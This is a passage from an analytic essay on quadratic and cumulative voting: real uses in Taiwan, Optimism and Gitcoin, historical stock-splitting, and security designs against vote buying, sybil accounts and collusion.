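In 2019, Taiwan's government added a quadratic public vote to its annual Presidential Hackathon, then in its second year, in which teams propose ways to improve public services. In 2020 every citizen certified on the government's online participation platform received 99 points, according to *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* (2020), a post by PDIS, a digital-innovation team within the government. Ten votes for one team would have taken 100 points, so a voter could give a team at most nine, which took 81 points and left 18 for others.

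The organisers publish the number of supporters and votes for each team. In 2020, 9,536 of 10,713 participants voted, according to the official results in Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票結果 公告*. The 2024 vote drew 7,267 participants, the Presidential Hackathon (2024) announced. Dividing votes by supporters gives a rough idea of how far people concentrated their points:

| Year | Subject of the proposal | Supporters | Votes | Votes per supporter |
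|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Medical supplies | 437 | 3,477 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | Disaster response | 273 | 2,178 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | Local elders' memories in virtual reality | 153 | 756 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | Cigarette litter | 43 | 73 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | Legal information | 151 | 962 | 6.4 |
| 2020 | Planting | 100 | 292 | 2.9 |

If the budget in 2024 was still 99 points, supporters of the medical-supplies team came close to the maximum of nine votes each. At least 285 of the 437 must have given it seven or more votes, and seven votes use about half the budget. The respondents in Quarfoot and colleagues' survey mostly spread their credits thinly, but they had no friends or colleagues among the options. People who come to support one team may concentrate their votes on it under either linear or quadratic pricing.

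A successful campaign for votes would be expected to produce such totals, so they are not evidence of false identities or of deals between teams. A deal would have helped both teams, though. If all 437 supporters of the medical-supplies team and all 273 supporters of the disaster-response team had cast seven votes for each team, using 98 points per person, each team would have received 4,970 votes, far more than either got.

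At the linear price, the larger team would have refused the deal. Its supporters could give it 43,263 votes by putting all their votes on it, while an even split by both groups would give each team only 35,145. The disaster-response team would gain from the deal but would have nothing to offer in return.

The incentive to manipulate the vote was also limited, because the public did not choose the winners. Judges selected the final ten teams, which included the medical-supplies team but not the disaster-response team (Presidential Hackathon, *2024總統盃黑客松_複審入選前 10 強團隊*, 2024). For the 2026 competition, the Presidential Hackathon (2026) offers each of five winning teams NT$200,000 and a trophy from the president.

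### Optimism's funding rounds

Optimism's voters have more money to distribute. Optimism chooses these "badgeholders" individually, so they cannot multiply their credits by opening accounts, but they can still make deals. Yu and colleagues, who had some funding from the Optimism Foundation, simulate 10,000 funding rounds to compare the voting rules Optimism has used. Each round has 374 projects and 133 voters with equal budgets. Most voters give small amounts to many projects and larger amounts to a few.

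Yu and colleagues then simulate two kinds of attack. In a "voter attack" on the quadratic rule, two voters split their budgets between each other's favourite projects. In a "project attack", the supporters of several projects coordinate their votes. To measure the damage, they add up the squared changes in each project's share of the money, divide by the sum of the squared original shares, and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means that no project's share changed.

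| Rule | Voter attack | Project attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013–0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4–0.5 | 9,050–9,250 |
| Median | 0.04–0.07 | 9,140–9,300 |

Based on these figures, Yu and colleagues judge quadratic voting to be by far the most robust rule and tentatively recommend it. This seems to contradict their proof that two colluding voters gain 41% under quadratic voting and nothing under a mean that counts every voter.

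This is because the attacks differ from rule to rule. In the voter attack on the mean, an attacker gives a tiny amount to every project except a favourite, which gets the rest. This is called plumping, and it requires no partner. A voter who wants to help one project as much as possible would do the same under any linear rule, so the score measures how far a plumped ballot moves the result, not what anyone gains by colluding.

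The scores above 9,000 also imply a very large attack, because with 374 projects they mean that roughly half the money or more has moved. Under the mean, each voter controls only 1/133 of the total, so at least 60 voters would have to take part. It is not obvious that a voting rule should stop 60 of 133 voters from funding a project they all want to fund.

The simulation shows one strength of quadratic voting. A voter who spreads a budget evenly over 374 projects casts about 19 times as many votes in total as one who spends it all on a single project. When most people spread their credits widely, the few who concentrate theirs therefore have less effect on the shares than they would under a linear rule. This advantage shrinks if the others also concentrate their credits.

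Deals are easier to sustain when the same people vote in every round, so Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters regularly, although this means losing some expertise.

The median, which Optimism adopted after trying quadratic voting and the mean, has a different weakness, because a single vote can change it sharply. Suppose four voters give a project 0 and four give it 100. The mean and the median are both 50, but one more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44 and the median to 0. Optimism added a minimum number of votes in the third round and upper and lower limits in the fourth, but Yu and colleagues think attacks remain plausible. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated voters, so it cannot show whether badgeholders made deals in any of the four rounds.

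### Gitcoin and quadratic funding

Gitcoin Grants supports open-source software and other shared projects, many connected with the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone with an online account can donate to a project, and a central fund adds to the donations through quadratic funding. Quadratic funding differs from quadratic voting because donors spend their own money and the result is a sum for each project rather than a list of winners.

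The formula takes the square root of each donation, adds up the roots and squares the total. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on is due

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

and the fund pays the difference between this and what the donors gave. Here is what a project is due when it raises $100 in different ways:

| Donations | Total due | Added by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| $100 from one account | $100 | $0 |
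| $25 from each of four accounts | $400 | $300 |
| $1 from each of 100 accounts | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The fund is meant to reward broad support, but the formula counts accounts rather than people. Someone who divides a donation equally among L accounts multiplies the total due by L. Splitting gains more here than under quadratic voting, where dividing a fixed stock of credits equally among L accounts multiplies the votes by √L.

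Two real donors can get the same effect by trading. If each gives $100 to a different project, neither project attracts matching money. If both donors instead give $50 to each project, each project is due $200.

In practice the fund has a fixed size, so the organisers scale the payments down to fit. Suppose $10,000 is available and an honest project has 100 donors who give $1 each. A fraudster enters a fake project and gives it $1 from each of 100 accounts. The two projects qualify for the same amount, so each receives $5,000. The fraudster also gets the $100 back, since it went to their own project.

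Under linear matching, the fraudster would gain nothing from using false accounts but could still commit the fraud. If the fund divided its money in proportion to each project's total donations, the fraudster could claim the same $5,000 with $100 from a single account, or $9,000 with $900. A matching fund with a linear rule therefore has to check where donations come from and who owns each project, but not how many accounts a donor has.

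The scale of such fraud is hard to measure because the number of suspicious accounts depends on the method used to flag them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are false, and a screening method catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 450 false accounts and 475 honest ones, so organisers who relied on it would put the fraud rate at about 9% when the true rate is 5%. Donors who trade support under their own names are even harder to detect, because each account belongs to a real person.

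### Shareholders who split their stock

Companies faced the same problem long before blockchains. Until 1773, a shareholder in the English East India Company needed £500 of stock to vote, and no one had more than one vote however much they owned. A holder of £10,000 could control 20 votes instead of one by transferring the stock in lots of £500 to friends who would vote as instructed.

In the 1760s the factions around Robert Clive and Laurence Sulivan split stock on a large scale as they fought for control of the East India Company. Friends and dependants held the stock just long enough to vote and then gave it back. Splitting resembled a sybil attack, except that the extra voters were real people whom the owner had to trust.

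Parliament responded in 1767 with an act that required shareholders to have held their stock for six months before voting. In the preamble, it complained of people who split large holdings and made temporary transfers to multiply their votes. The rule made splitting slower and riskier, since the owner had to leave the stock in other people's names for longer, but an owner willing to wait could still gain just as many votes.

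The Regulating Act of 1773 lengthened the holding period to a year and changed the price of a vote. One vote now required £1,000 of stock, two required £3,000, three £6,000 and four, the maximum, £10,000. The first vote therefore required £1,000 of stock, the second a further £2,000, the third £3,000 and the fourth £4,000. This is very close to quadratic pricing, in which successive votes cost 1, 3, 5 and 7 credits.

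| Stock | Votes in one name | Votes if split into lots of £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| £3,000 | 2 | 3 |
| £6,000 | 3 | 6 |
| £10,000 | 4 | 10 |

Splitting a £10,000 holding now multiplied its votes by 2.5, compared with 20 under the old rule. Parliament had reduced the reward for splitting by giving large shareholders more votes in their own names and by doubling the smallest holding that carried a vote. The second change also took the vote away from holders of between £500 and £1,000 of stock.

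The first Bank of the United States had a similar scale in its 1791 charter. One share carried one vote, but further votes required more and more shares. A holder of 100 shares had 20 votes, and nobody could have more than 30. The same 100 shares split among 100 nominees would carry 100 votes. The charter allowed votes only on shares the holder had owned for at least three months, which guarded against last-minute transfers but not against nominees who kept the shares all year.

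## Security designs: secret ballots, voter registration and discounts for linked voters

Minimum holding periods slowed splitting but did not end it. Modern designs rely more on secret ballots, which make it hard for a buyer to check a bought vote, and on voter registration, which limits each person to one budget. Some also give less weight to voters who seem connected, or require a proposal to win under two different tallies.

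### Why a secret ballot makes votes hard to sell

If vote sellers can prove how they voted, buyers can wait for that proof before paying. Without proof, sellers can take the money and vote as they like, so a sensible buyer will offer little or nothing. A polling booth prevents proof by keeping everyone else out, but an electronic system may leave records that a voter can show to others.

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a system as receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they work with a coercer and break the rules to try. This is stronger than privacy because it also covers voters who want to reveal their votes.

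Quadratic and cumulative voting both need secret ballots, because a vote buyer can use a voter's whole ballot under either pricing rule. Ford suggests secrecy may matter even more under quadratic voting than in traditional elections, because secret deals let people avoid the rising price of additional votes. Secrecy also weakens vote trading, because neither partner can check that the other kept the deal.

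But people often keep promises that nobody can check. Secrecy is therefore better at preventing deals between strangers than deals between the people who can most easily trade votes. Ford doubts that any system could stop secret deals entirely without surveillance that would destroy voters' privacy and free choice.

### Park and Rivest's design for purchased credits

When voters buy credits with money, a record of what someone paid also reveals how many votes they cast. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, show that even an anonymous list of payments can help a vote buyer. In their example, v votes cost v² cents. The buyer finds two people who already support the buyer's candidate, tells each to spend exactly $42.13, and later looks for that amount on the list. Each payment buys about 65 votes, so the buyer gets about 130 votes for $84.26. One person would have to pay $168.52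 for the same number.

In their simplest solution, a voter pays v² cents in cash, receives a block of wax weighing v grams and drops it into one of two closed containers. Officials melt the wax before opening the containers, so that no trace of the separate blocks remains, and then weigh it.

The practical version uses encryption. One poll worker checks the voter's name against the register, and another gives the voter a code that does not identify them. The voter enters the code in a machine and chooses a candidate and a number of votes. The machine prints a paper ballot and a receipt with an encrypted copy of the vote. The voter can then either request proof that the machine encrypted the vote correctly and start again, or pay in cash and put the paper ballot in a box. The encrypted vote appears on a public website beside the voter's name, so the voter can compare it with the receipt.

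Anyone can add up the encrypted votes without reading them. Votes for one candidate count as positive numbers and votes for the other as negative, so the sign of the total gives the winner. The encryption also allows one multiplication, which is enough to square each encrypted vote and add up the payments. Several trustees must cooperate to decrypt the two totals, and observers can compare the payment total with the cash in the machines.

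The totals can reveal individual votes when few people take part. If three voters cast 3, −2 and 4 votes, the public learns that the votes add up to 5 and the payments to 29 cents. No other three whole numbers fit both totals, so the public can work out the three votes, but not who cast which. In a large electorate, the totals reveal almost nothing about any one person.

Park and Rivest insist on cash at the polling place because banks keep records of card payments. They advise against having a cash machine there, since withdrawals would hint at how many votes people bought. For online surveys they suggest Zerocash, a digital currency designed to hide the payer, the recipient and the amount. But if people bought the currency only to vote, the size of their purchases would reveal much the same information.

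Refunds create further risks. If each voter received the payment of the person beside them in the queue, two friends could stand together, swap payments and cast any number of votes at no net cost. Pairing voters at random prevents this, but voters who knew who their partner was would learn how much that person had paid. Dividing the money equally among all voters avoids both problems. Giving it all to one randomly chosen voter also avoids them, and requires only one payment.

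If voters are issued credits, the cash and refunds are unnecessary. With either credits or cash, friends can still agree to spread their votes. Park and Rivest offer no way to stop voters from pooling their money, and call the problem intrinsic to quadratic voting. They also oppose online voting in government elections.

### Checking a budget without seeing the ballot

Even with issued credits, an electronic system has to check that nobody has overspent, and it should do so without exposing anyone's choices. In *End-to-End Verifiable Quadratic Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, Pereira and Rønne describe a scheme in which each voter publishes two sealed numbers, the vote and its price, with a proof that the price is the square of the vote. Another proof shows that the voter's remaining budget is not negative.

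The voter must also prove that the vote lies within a permitted range, because the arithmetic behind the seals wraps round like a clock. If it wrapped at 101, for example, 45 squared would come out as 5 instead of 2,025, and a cheat could cast 45 votes for 5 credits. Real systems wrap at enormous numbers, but the same trick would work without the range check. An encrypted cumulative ballot does not need the proof about squares, but it does need a range check, or a voter could cast 1,100 votes for one option and −1,000 for another, for a total of 100.

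A quadratic ballot takes little extra computation. Pereira and Rønne estimate that a 2012 laptop processor can prepare one for a single question in less than a hundredth of a second. However, they say their scheme is not receipt-free, since a voter can open the sealed numbers to prove to a buyer how they voted. They leave this problem to future work, and warn that a coercer who can see a voter's budget may be able to check that the voter abstained.

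*QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the central counting authority. Anyone can compute the result once all the ballots are in, and voters learn nothing beyond the tally and their own ballot. Each ballot carries a short proof that the squares of its hidden votes add up to the required total. Voting takes a few milliseconds, and counting took at most 255 milliseconds in tests based on real DAO votes.

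This kind of secrecy protects voters from curious onlookers, but preventing a voter from deliberately helping a buyer check a vote also requires receipt-freeness. QV-net also applies its rules to each account separately, so it does not stop a token holder from splitting tokens across accounts, as *Concave is the New Linear* points out.

### MACI and votes that the voter can secretly cancel

In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a system to prevent voters from obtaining receipts that prove how they voted. Each registered voter has a private key, a secret number for signing messages. Voters send encrypted messages to a public blockchain, either to vote or to replace their key. A coordinator decrypts the messages in order, ignores any signed with a replaced key, and publishes the result with a proof that the count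 is correct.

A vote seller can show the buyer an encrypted vote and prove what it contains, but cannot prove that they had not already replaced their key. If they had, the coordinator would ignore that vote and count a different one. Selling the key itself is also risky, because anyone who holds it can take the deposit the voter paid when registering.

MACI works with quadratic and other ballots. A dishonest coordinator cannot block votes or falsify the count, but can read every vote and could tell a briber how people voted. MACI's developers call this a long-standing issue, especially for DAOs that vote on large sums.

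In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one reader suggested that a buyer could point a camera over the seller's shoulder. Someone replied that few people would put up with this, that the seller might vote again on another computer, and that the system would still stop bribes arranged entirely online. But even online bribes could work if special hardware held the key and prevented the voter from changing it, because the buyer could then rely on the hardware instead of the voter.

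Austgen and colleagues built a prototype of a "Dark DAO", a secret vote-buying scheme that uses trusted hardware to pay people only if they vote as directed. They consider such schemes a realistic future threat but not a current one, because a few large holders still dominate most DAOs.

Voting at home also exposes people to older forms of pressure, whether votes are priced quadratically or linearly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) notes that a coercer may watch a person vote, take their credentials and vote in their place, or stop them from voting at all. Letting people vote again later helps only if the coercer leaves before the deadline.

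### When the results identify the voter

If votes depend on holdings, an exact tally alone may reveal how people voted. If three shareholders hold 1,000, 300 and 7 shares, a linear result of 1,007 to 300 shows that the first and third voted together, as does a square-root result of 34.3 to 17.3.

One response is to add random noise to the published figures. *B-Privacy* tests this on 2,503 proposals from 27 DAOs and finds that it makes bribing voters on the basis of the tally about 3.5 times as expensive on average. Li and Li (2026), in *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure*, go further and hide the weighted tally even from those who run the count, so voters learn who won but not how close the contest was.

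The way a ballot is filled in can also identify the voter. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes this attack in elections where people rank many candidates. A vote buyer asks the voter to rank a particular candidate first, followed by unpopular candidates in an unusual order, and later looks for that order among the ballots. According to *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019), the same attack is possible whenever there are many ways to fill in a ballot.

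A vote seller can use spare credits to sign a ballot with a pattern of votes that the buyer will recognize. Suppose there are ten projects and each voter has 100 credits. A buyer might want a seller to give one project 90% of the votes they could give it, and use the remaining credits for the signature. On a cumulative ballot, the seller gives the project 90 votes and can divide the other ten among the remaining projects in 43,758 ways. On a quadratic ballot with whole votes, nine votes for the project use 81 credits, and the other 19 allow 34,193 patterns. Under either system, a buyer could assign a different pattern to each of several thousand sellers.

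Organisers can prevent this by publishing only the totals. Park and Rivest's design does so, and *STAR-Vote* (2012), the election system they took as a model, also avoids publishing the full set of ballots. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* proposes leaving some ballots unrevealed, so that a vote seller who disobeyed the buyer can claim that the promised ballot is among them. *vVote* (2014), by contrast, describes a receipt-free system with no defence against signatures, which the existing paper ballots already allowed.

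A smaller budget also helps. With ten credits instead of 100, a cumulative voter who gives nine to the buyer's project has only nine ways to place the last credit. Publishing only the totals, however, would not let the public recheck a count like Aarau's, because the method of equal shares depends on which projects each person supported.

### Registration and the price of an identity

Hiding votes does not stop someone who controls many identities, because such a person can "collude with themselves", as one reply in the MACI discussion put it. Organisers who issue equal credits therefore need an accurate list of voters for both quadratic and cumulative voting. Cities have electoral rolls and clubs have membership lists, but online groups often have neither.

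Proof-of-personhood systems are meant to fill this gap by giving each person one credential. Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID uses people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport collects evidence from other accounts. Other systems check everyone at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. *DAWO voting* (2026) describes Encointer, whose users attend simultaneous in-person meetings, and Idena, whose users all solve puzzles online within the same two minutes. The puzzles work only as long as people solve them better than software does.

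*Concave is the New Linear* argues that such systems may require people to give up private information, exclude those who cannot or will not enrol, and fail to stop attackers from collecting credentials. It concludes that these systems protect a vote only if another credential costs the attacker more than it is worth.

Suppose a project will receive $200,000 if it wins, but trails by 2,000 votes on a quadratic ballot. Each false identity can add ten votes, so the project needs 201 of them, which cost about $6,000 at $30 each. To make the attack unprofitable, each identity would have to cost about $1,000, including the risk of punishment. The same reasoning applies to a cumulative ballot, where each identity adds 100 votes but the gap is likely to be larger.

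An attacker can buy credentials from real people instead of fooling the registration system. If people will sell their credentials for $30, an extra identity costs $30, however good the biometric scans are. Each credential gives the buyer a whole ballot, and secret voting doesn't protect against this if the buyer casts the vote.

### Discounts for linked voters

Secrecy does little to stop friends from trading votes, so some designers try to remove the reason to trade. They developed two kinds of discount for quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, and both can be adapted to quadratic voting.

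A group-based discount adds the members' credits together before taking the square root. The two residents who split their credits equally between the library and the playground gave each project 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1 votes. If the organiser treats them as a group, each project gets √(50 + 50) = 10 votes, which one resident could have given it alone, so the residents gain nothing by trading.

A pairwise limit looks at each pair of voters. The square of the library's 14.1 votes is 200, of which 100 comes from the credits the two residents spent. The other 100 comes from multiplying their votes together (2 × 7.07 × 7.07), and the organiser reduces this part according to how much the two ballots overlap. One formula multiplies it by

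M / (M + a)

where a is the product of the pair's votes on each option, added up over all the options, and M is a number the organiser chooses. A lower M gives a larger discount. The table uses an M of 100:

| How the organiser treats two people who each give the library 50 credits | Votes for the library |
|---|---|
| No discount | 14.1 |
| Pairwise limit, no other option in common | 12.9 |
| Pairwise limit, both also give the playground 50 credits | 12.2 |
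| Group discount | 10 |

A cumulative ballot doesn't need these discounts, because the two residents' credits always add up to 100 votes. If an organiser treated the whole electorate as one group, each option's quadratic tally would be the square root of the total credits spent on it, so the options would finish in the same order as on a cumulative ballot.

A discount for linked voters can penalise people who vote alike only because they want the same thing. Suppose 25 parents each independently spend 100 credits on a playground. Together they cast 250 votes. If the organiser treats them as a group because they belong to the same school association, they have only 50, as many as five unconnected residents who each spend 100 credits.

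Past votes are no better a guide to who is colluding. Austgen and colleagues measure how concentrated power is in a DAO by treating people who prefer the same result in every election as a single bloc. That is reasonable for their purpose, but members of a bloc may never have met, and a discount based on these blocs would penalise them simply for agreeing.

People can also game the discounts. Traders might leave an association before the vote, or spread their deals over many partners so that no two ballots overlap much. An opponent of the playground might encourage its supporters to join the same club so that their votes are discounted. Pairwise limits require the organiser to compare individual ballots, or to build software that compares them while encrypted, which makes a secret vote harder to run.

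### Requiring two kinds of approval

*Concave is the New Linear* recommends combining square-root voting with other checks, such as requiring a majority in both a linear and a square-root tally. An attacker could win the square-root tally with fewer tokens by splitting them across accounts, but would still need enough tokens to win the linear tally.

This makes it harder to pass a harmful proposal, but easier to block a good one, because an attacker who wants to stop a proposal has to defeat it in only one tally. In the paper's replay of Uniswap votes, slightly more than $74,900 would be enough to defeat a proposal in the square-root tally, even if everyone else voted in favour.

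With issued credits, the linear tally can block a vote trade. The two residents who won the library by trading quadratic votes would lose the linear tally by 104 to 100, so the library would fail. The rule suits yes-or-no questions better than a choice among several projects, where the two tallies might produce different winners.

The other option is to require a square-root majority and support from a minimum number of verified people. If the minimum is 500 and credentials cost $30, an attacker who starts with no supporters has to spend another $15,000. Opponents cannot use false identities to stop a proposal from reaching the minimum, because only votes in favour count towards it. But a worthwhile proposal may fail because too few people turn out.

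### What the organiser has to run

For an organiser, the work depends more on the source of the credits and the technology than on the price alone:

| Task | Cumulative | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of voters when everyone gets equal credits | Yes | Yes |
| Find out who owns which accounts when votes depend on holdings | No | Yes |
| Keep ballots secret and free of receipts | Yes | Yes, with more at stake because small deals pay |
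| Check each voter's budget | Add up the votes | Add up the squares |
| Check encrypted ballots | Prove the range and the total | Also prove the squares |
| Apply discounts to linked voters | No | Optional |

Software made for separate yes-or-no votes may not be enough for a quadratic ballot. *Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy* explains that existing blockchain systems for voting on single projects do not let a person divide voting power among several. Running these systems side by side would not ensure that a voter stayed within one budget. A cumulative ballot also needs one budget shared across projects, but checking it takes only simple addition.

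A club of 200 members can run either a quadratic or a cumulative vote with a membership list, slips of paper and a closed box. For a quadratic vote, the secretary could print the credits needed for one to four votes (1, 4, 9 and 16) on each slip, and the counters would need a little longer to check the sums. Square-root voting adds much more work for a DAO that now gives one vote per token. The DAO can keep linear voting without knowing who its members are, but for square-root voting it also has to enrol people, replace lost credentials, investigate duplicates and hear appeals from those it has turned away.
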